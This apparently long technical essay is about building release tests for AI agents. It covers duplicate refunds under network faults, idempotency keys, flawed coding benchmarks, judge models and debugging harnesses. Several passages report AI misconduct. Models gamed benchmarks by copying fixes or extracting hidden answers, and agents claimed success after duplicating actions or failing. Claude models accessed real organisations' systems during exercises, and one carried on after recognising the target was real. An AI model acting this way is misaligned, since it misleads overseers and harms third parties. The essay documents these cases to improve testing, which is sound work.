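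For *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built LIMBO, a test environment for studying how agents handle this problem. LIMBO simulates six services (social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment), can inject 12 faults, and records every effect in a ledger. Nine models worked through tasks such as charging customers for an invoice and notifying the finance department. Li graded 25,930 runs, some in a simple loop and the rest in one of three production harnesses: Codex CLI, Hermes or GitHub Copilot CLI. Each task ended with a request that every action happen exactly once. Li counted a second charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

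### Lost, late and repeated requests

The results for the six strongest models depend heavily on the fault:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What the service does | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | A timeout | Does the work at once | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | A server error | Does the work at once | 8% |
| Request still in flight | A timeout | Does the work 90 seconds after the agent sent the request | 56% |
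| Double delivery | Success | Does the work twice | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually looked up the record before retrying. That works when the reply was lost, because the record already exists. The two weaker models in the comparison checked less often and duplicated the action in 18% of runs with a lost reply and 47% of runs with a misleading error.

When the request is still in flight, the same check finds nothing, because nothing has happened yet. The agent concludes that the request failed and sends another, and then the first one arrives. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before retrying still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using a search or list that lags behind the real records. They waited out the documented lag from the moment of the error, but the lag starts only when the late request takes effect.

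In double delivery, the call appears to succeed, so the agent has no reason to check. All six models scored 74% or 75% on it, so the score probably depends mostly on how many of LIMBO's write operations lacked protection, and little on the model.

LIMBO can also stop a batch write halfway, for instance after two of four database rows. The agent gets a timeout and has to work out which rows are missing. In a later experiment with four models, 25% of these runs ended with duplicated rows.

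Agents seldom reported duplicated actions. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Checking only the agent's final message will miss most duplicates, so a gate has to count effects in the ledger.

### Why checking before a retry is not enough

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the in-flight problem unless the agent knows how long a request can take. The proof works by comparing two situations that look identical to the agent.

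Suppose the shop's agent always finishes a refund within ten minutes, and the payments company's list of refunds lags by two minutes. If the first request is lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending another, say after eight minutes. Now suppose the first request is instead stuck in a queue and will go through after 15 minutes. At eight minutes the agent has seen the same timeout and the same list without the refund, so it again sends another request, and the customer gets a second $30 seven minutes later.

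The same reasoning applies to any deadline. If an agent always finishes within time T and the records lag by λ, a request that takes longer than T + λ will produce a duplicate. An agent can avoid duplicates only by sometimes leaving the work undone.

A known time limit removes the difficulty. If the payments company guaranteed that no request takes effect after two minutes, the agent could wait for two minutes plus the lag, check the list and act safely. Li tested this by making the harness wait before it checked. When every late request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait raised exactly-once success (the share of runs that did all the work and repeated none of it) from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, success was only 84% even with a one-hour wait, and the average run took 50 minutes.

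Checking still prevents many duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper around the tools that checked whether an action had already taken effect before allowing a retry. At the highest fault rate, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% of runs on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The experiment was small, with one model and 25 runs per setting, but the remaining duplicates are what we would expect from Li's proof when records lag.

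*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule that a gate can use. A retry is justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat has no further effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An agent that breaks this rule may still avoid a duplicate, because the first attempt may have failed. Engineers should therefore run each test in every situation that fits what the agent sees, so that a retry that happens to be harmless in one situation creates a duplicate in another.

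### Why idempotency keys work

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, however often it arrives. LIMBO's billing service follows the convention of Stripe, a payments company. When a key arrives again, the service returns the original result if the arguments are the same and refuses the request if they differ.

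In Li's second proof, the caller sends a request with a key and repeats it with the same key until it gets an answer. The original request (even if it arrives late), its retries and any second delivery all carry that key, so at most one of them takes effect. At least one does, because the caller keeps trying until it gets an answer. If a batch is interrupted, the service must also resume it where it stopped.

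To measure the effect, Li added keys to every LIMBO operation that a repeat could duplicate, described the new input to the models, and changed nothing else. Four models attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across all faults, from 61% to 9% for requests in flight, and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

The remaining duplicates involved missing or changed keys. Li examined retries of requests that were still in flight. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused one. In two other retries, the agent invented a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Li suggests that the harness should set one key for each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies.

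The harness then needs a rule for what counts as one action. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments and the current time period. With that key, a customer who returned two $30 items from the same order in one period could get only one refund, while a retry in the next period would get a new key and could pay the customer twice. The return number would be a better key, because each return should lead to one refund. It also covers cases where the model calls the tool twice although nothing has failed, the complaint in the title of the developer-forum thread *Why is ChatGpt calling my app two times*.

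Keys also expire. In the tool contract that Liu and colleagues simulate, the service stores a key for 24 hours. If a refund times out on Friday and a manager tells the agent to try again on Monday, the service will no longer recognize the old key and could issue a second refund.

A key prevents duplicates only if the service checks it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business workflows and cut off the service's reply after the work was done. The agents attached keys to all their changes, but only three of the services checked them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 33% of the cases that they could complete without a fault. When all 12 services checked the keys, recovery rose to 97% and there were no duplicates. Keys didn't help when a fault interrupted a multi-step change partway through. In the four workflows where *UndoBench* could test this, agents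 with keys never recovered, because preventing a repeat of one step doesn't repair the steps around it.

An idempotency key also doesn't show whether an action happened. Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed and replayed an agent's tool calls in a small test system. With keys and a service that honoured them, none of 200 cases produced a repeated effect, compared with 117 of 200 with simpler designs. Removing the step that checks with the service after a crash caused no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the effect, the system could not determine whether the action had taken place. The full design, which also kept tamper-evident records, ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one.

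### What the model, the harness and the tool can each fix

A better model helps prevent duplicates when a check can show whether the action already happened. For those faults, Li attributes 53% of the explained variation in duplicates to the choice of model. For late requests and double deliveries, the choice of model accounts for only 8%, and the tool contract accounts for 81%. Prompts help with the same faults as better models. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, duplicates on those faults rose from 12% to 22%, and from 29% to 51% among the weaker models. Someone shortening a prompt could delete that sentence because it seems obvious.

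With the same models, the production harnesses produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for the simple loop. Hidden retries made a large difference. Many client libraries resend a failed request automatically, and when Li added this behaviour, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The library resends the request before the model learns that anything went wrong, so even a careful model has no chance to check. Munjal, in slides for an MCP developer summit, counts five layers that may each retry on their own. The attempts multiply across layers, so if a harness tries each call four times and the library beneath it does the same, the payments company can receive 16 requests for one refund.

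A protective layer in the harness can also increase duplicates. Li built one that checked the records before any repeat and notified the model that it would do so. It raised the exactly-once success of the weakest of the four models from 59% to 76%. But GPT-6 Sol handed only 3% of its in-flight cases to a human operator, down from 12%, and its duplicates on that fault rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on the check, which could not detect the pending request. Even a hypothetical layer with access to every pending request reached only 87% exactly-once success, mainly because nothing on the agent's side can stop a double delivery to a service without keys.

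Changes to the tool help most with these faults. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) kept the models, tasks and underlying service the same and changed only the interface the agent used. An interface designed to make repeated calls safe cut the rate of duplicated actions after a lost reply by an average of 56.9 percentage points across Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

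Keys work best if the model never handles them. Liu and colleagues showed models the valid key along with an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. The experiment covers only four software tasks and a few phrasings, but a harness that attaches the key itself avoids the problem.

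### How much weight LIMBO can bear

Li deliberately injected the faults in LIMBO, so its percentages don't show how often duplication happens in ordinary use. If the shop handled 2,000 returns a day and one refund call in 1,000 stayed in flight after a timeout, with a 56% chance of duplication, it would make about one double payment a day. None of these studies measures how often real services behave this way, so the shop would have to look at its own logs.

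Li's single-author study used simulated services and 12 types of task. Li planned the main experiment in advance but added several others later, including those on universal keys, waiting and the deleted sentence. The simulated keys also work perfectly, which real ones may not. But the "exactly once" sentence probably makes the duplicate rates lower than they would be for agents with ordinary instructions. The two main conclusions don't depend on the percentages. The proofs show that checking has a limit and that keys can overcome it, and Sah and colleagues found the same large benefit from keys with different tasks and services.

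### The release tests

Engineers can begin with the handler alone, since a fault there will defeat any agent. They send these requests without a model and count the payments:

| Requests to the handler | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The same key and the same $30 refund twice | One payment, and the original result both times |
| The same key, first with $30 and then with $60 | One payment of $30 and a refusal |
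| Two copies with the same key at the same moment | One payment |
| A crash after the payment but before the reply, then a retry with the same key | One payment |
| Two separate $30 returns with different keys | Two payments |

Munjal's slides recommend the tests with simultaneous copies and a crash, and note that emails and usage charges are effects too. A handler that pays once but sends the customer two confirmations is faulty. The last test catches a handler that prevents duplicates by refusing legitimate refunds.

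The other tests cover the path from the harness to the tool. Engineers put a small program between the two that can interfere with requests and replies. This also works with the payments company's own server, through a test account. The program creates five situations:

- It discards the request and returns a timeout.
- It forwards the request and discards the reply.
- It returns a timeout, holds the request, and forwards it after the agent has tried again.
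- It forwards the request twice and returns one reply.
- It lets the first half of a batch through and then returns a timeout.

The first situation is a control, because an agent that never retried would pass the next two but leave the customer in the first without a refund. In the third, engineers should release the held request only after the retry, because a timer might release it too early. They should count the payments once every held request has gone through, which may be long after the agent has reported success.

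If the tool accepts keys, each situation should end with exactly one payment per return, and a second payment should block the release. As with injected instructions, the clearest test uses a scripted agent, in this case one that retries every failed call without checking anything. If it can't cause a double payment through the real harness and handler, a real model's retries can't either. The gate should still run the real model enough times to measure how often it finishes the work and reports problems honestly.

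The same program can count how many requests leave the harness for each call the model makes. If the baseline sends one and the candidate sends three, someone has switched on a hidden retry. Engineers should repeat these tests after any change to the harness's timeout. If refunds normally take eight seconds and an update cuts the timeout from ten seconds to five, every refund will seem to fail.

### Tools that do not accept keys

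In LIMBO's default services, only two of the 11 operations that need a key accept one, and other services probably accept keys about as often or less often. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint. Wang notes that the July 2026 version of the protocol doesn't determine whether a particular change is safe to repeat. Engineers can check the label by sending the same call twice.

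OpenAI's *Plugins* lets developers label a tool as read-only only if it has no side effects and is safe to retry. It also asks that tools be "safe to retry where possible" or state when a retry may repeat an effect, so a tool without idempotency keys can meet the guideline with a warning in its description. Li tested such warnings, and they didn't reduce duplicates, which went from 22% to 24%. A gate shouldn't accept a warning as a substitute for protection against duplicates.

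Some tools are safe to repeat without a key. For example, a service can reject a full refund if it has already refunded the charge in full. That check wouldn't stop a repeat of the shop's $30 refund, because a $180 order has room for six of them. The handler will reject the second one if it limits each refund to the amount still owed. It has to check that amount and record the payment as a single operation, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. Song Xu's test system had a similar protection for one type of change, which required a case to be in a particular state. The first request changed the state, so the service rejected every repeat, even in the designs without keys.

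Failing that, the payments company could document a time limit for requests, or offer a status lookup that shows pending requests as well as completed ones. Either would let the agent retry safely after a timeout, though neither would prevent a double delivery.

Without any of these protections, the gate shouldn't require the agent to always finish the refund and never pay twice, because no agent can tell a vanished request from a late one. The gate should instead pass an agent that stops, reports the outcome as unknown and asks for help. With double deliveries, the agent can't do even that, so someone has to compare the payments with the returns afterwards.

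Stopping to ask an operator reduced duplicates in LIMBO. Operations whose result the agent could not look up had a duplicate rate of 13%, compared with about 30% for those it could, because agents without a way to check usually asked the operator. That operator could see the true state of every failed request and answered after 15 minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds had already arrived. The shop's staff would have neither advantage. Before they pay again, they need to ask the payments company whether the first request is still pending, because they can learn no more from the list of refunds than the agent could.

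## How far can the tests themselves be trusted?

A gate can mislead in four ways. First, the test environment may differ from production. The tests for duplicates count payments in a stand-in system. If the stand-in honours every idempotency key and the payments company's live server ignores some, the candidate passes and customers still get two refunds. Second, a gate can reject correct behaviour, for instance if a test expects one $30 payment and the agent refunds two $15 items separately. Third, it can accept wrong behaviour, as the check that looked only for a "processed" refund accepted one for $180. Fourth, the test inputs may not exercise the change. If the model fills in the amount in every test conversation, the new default in `create_refund` is never used.

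### Tests that reject correct work

The best evidence about faulty tests comes from public coding benchmarks, which outsiders can inspect. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of a bug, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. Those tests come from the developers who originally fixed the bug.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one problem asked for a diagram tool that could read Python's type hints. Its tests imported the function `get_annotation`, which the description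 never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

These 138 problems were not a random sample. The flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, but the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among those, because engineers tend to investigate failures, not passes. The benchmark had these flaws even though three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

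OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but neither count includes any broken tasks the filter missed. The two reviews differed most over tests that cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so a team that uses a model to check its tests may overlook those that are too lenient.

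An agent can also behave well in a way that no test author foresaw. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that led to a better solution for the user. Whether this should count as a pass depends on who runs the gate. An airline may not want its agent to look for loopholes in the airline's policy, so someone there should decide whether such a solution passes before the test can block a release.

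### Passing without doing the work

Some models also passed SWE-bench Pro tasks without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Hyrax (2026) summarises an audit by Cursor, which found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved the fix from the history or the web. When Cursor closed off both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen much further if the model had needed the retrieved fix in all of those runs, so the model could evidently solve many of the tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor makes a competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount.

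The way testers score runs in which a model cheats can greatly affect the result. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

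| How METR scores the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It also believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so rewriting a test may change its result even if the model stays the same.

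The shop faces a simpler version of this problem. If the agent can read the file of expected refunds, it can pass every test by copying them. The shop should keep the answers out of reach and decide, before seeing any results, that a run that uses them counts as a failure. It should also report how often this happens in each version, because a candidate that exploits faults in the tests more often than the baseline has got worse, even if its other scores have improved.

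### One input that exercises the change

A fair test that nobody can cheat is still useless if it misses the change. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with code repairs, not live agents. They used 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the SQLite database. Some changes made old programs fail visibly, while others altered their results without an error. For instance, after one update, Python's `sum()` returned a more accurate number that no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger.

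For each task, Chen and colleagues listed every repair that could be built from a fixed set of code fragments, and ran them all. Their gate released a repair if it gave the right output on the visible inputs. They used hidden inputs to check whether each repair was correct. When the visible inputs were all typical, the gate released 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%. The gate blocked 1% of the correct repairs in both cases.

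The size of the improvement depends on the menu. With a larger menu the rate fell from 27.8% to 4.5%, because most of the added wrong repairs failed even on typical inputs. The researchers then added wrong repairs chosen because they looked right on typical inputs. On average across tasks, 16.8% of these still passed with the extra input. Some contained a limit that was slightly off, which a single input can easily miss. It therefore helps to test values on both sides of any limit in the release note.

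In a separate trial, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments:

| Model that wrote the program | Wrong programs released on typical inputs | Released with the extra input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The last row is based on only 23 wrong programs, so it is quite uncertain. Still, GPT-5.6 Luna made the fewest mistakes of the three models, and its mistakes were the hardest to catch. A gate that works well for one model may therefore work badly for a stronger one.

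A model can help write the test inputs. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to three inputs per task after seeing the release note and the required output checks, but not the program. These inputs cut the share of wrong repairs released to 7%, nearly as low as with the researchers' own input. Models were less reliable at predicting the correct output. When they also supplied the expected outputs for whole programs they had written, the resulting tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. For their own gate, Chen and colleagues ran the old program on the old version and used the result as the expected output.

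The shop can't take the expected result for `create_refund` from the old version, because the old handler returns an error when a call has no amount. It can instead take the result from the return record, which shows that the customer is owed $30.

### Test environments that hide faults

A stand-in can accept requests that the service it replaces would reject. In earlier work, Chen and colleagues found three repairs that passed the visible check even though they reused an old access token. The task required the program to log in again, but the stand-in accepted the old token.

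Agenta's *Agent release gate*, the test guide for a platform on which customers build and run agents, describes faults that went undetected because the relevant tests did not run. One database test was skipped because it could not reach a database, so a one-line syntax error survived 1,911 passing tests until a person hit it with their first live action. Another scenario ran with only one harness, and a serious fault in a different harness shipped. Agenta now tells its engineers to report any skipped test that matters for security or simultaneous requests as an untested claim. The guide also lists Agenta's main test program as broken, because an unfinished merge of two versions prevents it from starting. A release gate that relies on a program in this state will approve every change if it treats a missing result as a pass.

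The wording of test prompts can also hide faults. Agenta separates "coached" tests, which name the tool or operation to use, from tests that ask in a user's own words. When a person asked a Claude Haiku model to add a skill saved in a folder, the model invented a command syntax, and the system accepted it as ordinary data. None of the coached tests could have caught this. The shop's test customers should likewise write that one shirt doesn't fit, instead of asking for a partial refund of $30 on order 4417.

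### What the oracle observes

An oracle can only judge what it sees. The most useful evidence is therefore a record of what happened to the money or data, followed by the tool calls and then the agent's own account. Each can still mislead:

| What the oracle observes | A failure |
|---|---|
| Effects in the systems acted on | In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the records were correct, but the agent had changed them after its permission was withdrawn |
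| The tool calls made | In an Agenta test, the agent made the right call and the system approved it, then always refused to carry it out |
| The agent's own report | In three out of three trials at Agenta, a model copied a file to the wrong folder and claimed success |
| Another model's opinion | GPT-5.6 Luna called 11 of 40 sampled test contracts too strict, and none of three human reviewers agreed on any of the 11, as Chen and colleagues report |

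The shop should first compare the effects with the expected result, then use the calls to find actions that leave no trace in the final records. The agent's report can show whether the agent is honest, but it can't establish that the work is done, since agents often report success after duplicating an action. A judge model's opinion can't be given a fixed rank, because its value depends on what the model reads. If it sees only the agent's final message, it can repeat that message's errors and add its own.

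### How well model judges agree with people

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, compared two ways of using a model as a judge. They collected 800 runs in which agents carried out scientific research, from first idea to written report. Three experts labelled 50 of these runs for 45 kinds of failure, such as reporting a result that the agent's code does not produce.

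One judge was a single call to Claude Opus 5, which saw only the transcript. The other was an agent that could also open the data files, read the logs and run code, and it had to support each finding with specific evidence.

| Measure | Single call | Judge that inspects the files |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Share of the experts' failure labels it found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
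| Share of its own labels that were right | 70.2% | 85.4% |

The experts' agreement with one another reached 0.85 only after they had refined the categories over five rounds. The better judge still missed about one failure in five. Its advantage may not come from the files alone, because it also had a stricter procedure and rules based on earlier mistakes. Research reports are harder to judge than refunds, so a judge of refund conversations could do better or worse than these figures suggest.

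A judge model can give consistent verdicts and may still be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' audit, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 91% of their verdicts about the test contracts. But of 40 sampled contracts, the three human reviewers each found only one or two too strict, Claude Opus 5.5 found none, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model in Luna's family, objected to 13. One of the reviewers had helped write the contracts, but the other two reached almost the same verdicts. A team that replaces its judge model can therefore change what its gate blocks without changing the agent or the written standard.

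*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one way to reduce false alarms. The researchers tried their judging instructions on 100 random runs, compared the results with a small set of human-labelled transcripts, and rewrote the instructions. For every case that the judge, Claude Opus 5, called severe, GPT-5.6 Sol then made the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements. But a second model that checks only flagged cases cannot find failures the first one missed, so people also need to read a sample of the runs that passed.

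### Tests that cause damage

An agent with access to real tools can cause harm while it is being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during security exercises. The prompt described the exercises as a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left internet access on without either company knowing. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

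The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 runs. Six of those runs were involved in the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it disclosed the incidents had noticed nothing.

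Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also wants the companies that supply test environments to meet the same security standard. The models were not a dependable safeguard. The newest one stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising the same thing.

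The shop's tests could send real emails or pay real refunds in the same way. The handler still needs its production rules, but the shop should separate everything else. Test accounts should hold no money, live systems should reject the test credentials, and the test network should reach only the stand-ins and any supplier test account. Before each session, a program inside the test environment should try to contact the live payment system and an outside address, and the session should start only if both attempts fail. This matters most for the scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction, because it would use any opening. A monitor should also stop the run at the first unexpected connection.

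### Validating an oracle before it may block a release

A new oracle should first run beside the gate, where it can report failures but not stop a release. To earn the power to block, it has to get known cases right:

1. Engineers collect runs that people have confirmed as correct, with several acceptable routes to the same result. For the shop, these include one refund of $30 and two of $15.
2. They create bad runs by planting faults, such as the $180 default or a second payment. Some should end with a confident claim of success. They also add an agent that does nothing and one that copies the expected answers.
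3. They run the oracle on both groups and count wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted runs separately.
4. People review each disagreement between the oracle and the label, along with a sample of passes from ordinary runs. They should form their own view first, as the engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro did before they saw the automated analysis.
5. For each documented change to a tool, someone writes a new test from the release note and confirms that it fails when the fault is present. Chen and colleagues required that the old, unrepaired program fail on each extra input they wrote.
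6. The team makes a skipped test or a missing record count as no result. Agenta's session tests, for example, fail if the record they are supposed to read is empty.

The team has to repeat this whenever it changes the oracle, including the judge model and its instructions, or the stand-in systems.

The two error rates need separate limits because, when failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of runs, and the oracle catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 2% of the good runs. In 1,000 runs it would flag nine real failures and about 20 good runs, so roughly two flags in three would be false. People can use an oracle like this to choose which transcripts to read. Even the program that compares payments with returns has to pass the known cases, because it may contain bugs.

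A small set of known cases gives only limited assurance. If the oracle catches all of 100 planted faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be about 3%, and the team learns little about faults that nobody thought to plant. The team should add every failure found in production to the set. If a supplier changes a handler without a release note, the shop still depends on its daily tests.

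## When a test fails, how is the cause found?

When one of those daily tests fails, engineers usually start with the transcript. It contains the model's plain-language explanations, while the handler and most of the harness leave only data, so engineers tend to blame the model. Users who thought Claude had become worse in spring 2026 also blamed the model, but Anthropic traced the decline to a setting, the harness and the prompt.

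A more reliable method is to change one part, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the failure goes away. The early steps need no model, so they are quick and usually give the same answer every time:

1. Record every version and the starting state of the failed run.
2. Confirm from the actual effects that the failure is real.
3. Send the recorded tool calls to the old and new handlers, without a model.
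4. Feed the recorded model outputs through the old and new harness, and check the test environment.
5. Change only the model and repeat the runs.
6. If no single change explains the failure, test the changes in combination.

### Save the failed run

A team has to save the failed run before repeating it, because a second attempt may succeed and the conditions behind the failure may be hard to recreate. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 bugs that occurred only when the model produced a particular output and the harness reacted to it in a particular way. They found these bugs by reading 3,037 much-discussed bug reports from four open-source projects: the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI.

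The largest group, 108 bugs, produced wrong results without any crash or warning. In one, Codex had edited several files when its harness replaced the long conversation with a summary that left out the edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had not edited anything. The user's request and the agent's last message are not enough to reproduce this bug, because it depends on the length and contents of the whole conversation.

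The shop should therefore save the model's name and settings, the prompt, the harness version, the descriptors exactly as the model received them, and the permissions. It should also save the order and return records from before the run, the simulated time, any faults that the test environment injected, and the raw text that passed through the harness in both directions. It also has to note the time and ask the payments company which version of the handler was live. The shop needs this record to make sure that later comparisons start from the same conditions, but the record doesn't reveal the cause.

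### Check what happened to the money

If a test reports a duplicate refund, engineers check how many refunds the stand-in payment system recorded. If it recorded one, the oracle miscounted, and they can stop looking for a fault in the agent. If it recorded two, the money did move twice, but someone should check that the customer in the test data didn't return two items. This check shows what happened but not which part of the system caused it.

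A run can also be recorded as a success when nothing happened. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to request $54 through a payment app. The app rejected the agent's call because it left out the required `user_email` field, but the error never reached the harness, which recorded a success and closed the task. The cause could reasonably be the model's mistake, whatever lost the error, or the harness's acceptance of a task with no result, so it helps to ask which part changed and which part could have prevented the harm.

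### Send the calls to both handlers

Next, engineers restore the starting records and send the saved calls to the old handler, then restore the records again and send the same calls to the new one. For a duplicate refund, the results mean the following:

| Payments for one return | What this proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Old handler pays once, new handler pays twice | The tool now treats the same calls differently | Whether the supplier intended it, and why the model made those calls |
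| Both handlers pay twice | The new handler did not introduce the duplicate | Whether the model or the harness sent the second request, and whether a handler should have refused it |
| Both handlers pay once | These calls don't cause a duplicate under these conditions | Delays, lost replies, and other calls the model might make |

Engineers should replay the candidate's calls as well as the baseline's, because the baseline's successful refunds never trigger the new default in `create_refund`. If the old and new handlers return different results for a candidate call that omits the amount, the tool's contract has changed. The model may still have omitted the amount because of the new descriptor, the prompt or chance.

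A replay also sends the same saved calls in the same order. If the new handler's first reply would have led the model to do something else, the saved second call is no longer realistic. And when a supplier has already replaced the live server, the shop's stand-in may be the only version of the old handler left, and it may not match the original exactly.

Faults in tool servers are common enough to justify this step. Taraghi and colleagues collected 3,282 bug reports from 279 repositories that implement MCP servers and identified 407, about one in eight, as related to MCP. They sorted these by hand into five categories of fault, and practitioners confirmed all five in a survey. Most of the bugs were unrelated to MCP, so a strange-looking agent failure may come from an ordinary programming error in the server. The study didn't examine agent runs, and nobody has measured what share of failed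 runs server faults cause.

### Replay the model's outputs through the harness

The harness translates between the model and its tools in both directions, and either translation can go wrong. In one direction, it turns the model's text into a request to a tool. To test this, engineers can feed the same saved model output into the old and new harnesses and compare the requests they send. If the old harness sends one refund request and the new one sends two, the change in the harness caused the difference, because the model's output was the same in both runs.

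In their study of the 255 bugs, Chen and colleagues recommend saving or imitating the model output that triggered a failure, so that developers can test a repair without waiting for the model to produce it again. Their counts also suggest that the harness should have its own tests, because when the model gave a tool an unexpected value, the result depended heavily on the project. Eleven of 12 such bugs in LangChain ended in a crash, 13 of 29 in Gemini-CLI ended in a loop of retries, and five of seven in CrewAI showed the user an error message. A valid value can also cause a failure. In one Gemini-CLI report, the model described a code change in valid text that contained backticks. The harness passed the text through a command shell, which treated the words between the backticks as a command and dropped them from the description.

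The harness turns a tool's reply into text for the model. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (Patodiya, 2026) tested this step without calling a model. Patodiya wrote 18 fixed tool results, sent each through four frameworks (OpenAI's, Google's, Microsoft's and LangChain's), and recorded the output at each public interface. Repeated runs gave identical outcomes.

The test checked whether certain information survived, including separate data fields, error flags, and the type and address of attached files. In 13 cases, at least one framework kept information that a downstream program would need and another did not. Google's framework met every main requirement. OpenAI's kept the error flag where application code could read it, but did not send it to the model.

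In the most worrying case, a result's data field contained the decision "deny" while its text contained "allow". A program that read the text from OpenAI's framework got "allow" under the default settings and "deny" with a documented setting switched on. LangChain's equivalent setting exposed both answers, so a program could detect the conflict. Such a difference could decide whether a refund agent pays a customer, although the test involved no model and no real payments.

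Patodiya designed the 18 results to expose differences, so the count of 13 doesn't measure how often real agents fail. Some differences matter only to certain programs. OpenAI's framework failed seven of the eight tests with attached content, mainly because it added empty optional fields, and it passed seven of the eight when the test ignored those fields. If a field is present at one interface and missing at the next, something between the two removed it, but the comparison doesn't identify which function.

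Engineers should also test the environment at this point by running the unchanged baseline on tasks it has passed before. If it now fails, something outside the candidate has probably changed. For example, in a test described in *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B returned nothing for the last 12 of 24 tasks because Cho had used up the hosting service's daily allowance. Counting the blanks as failures would have given a score of 50%, but a repeat with a fresh allowance gave 87.5%.

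Replaying saved outputs can't show how the model would have responded to a new harness. If the harness now hides an error flag, the replay will expose the missing flag, but only new runs with a model can show whether the model then pays twice.

### Change only the model

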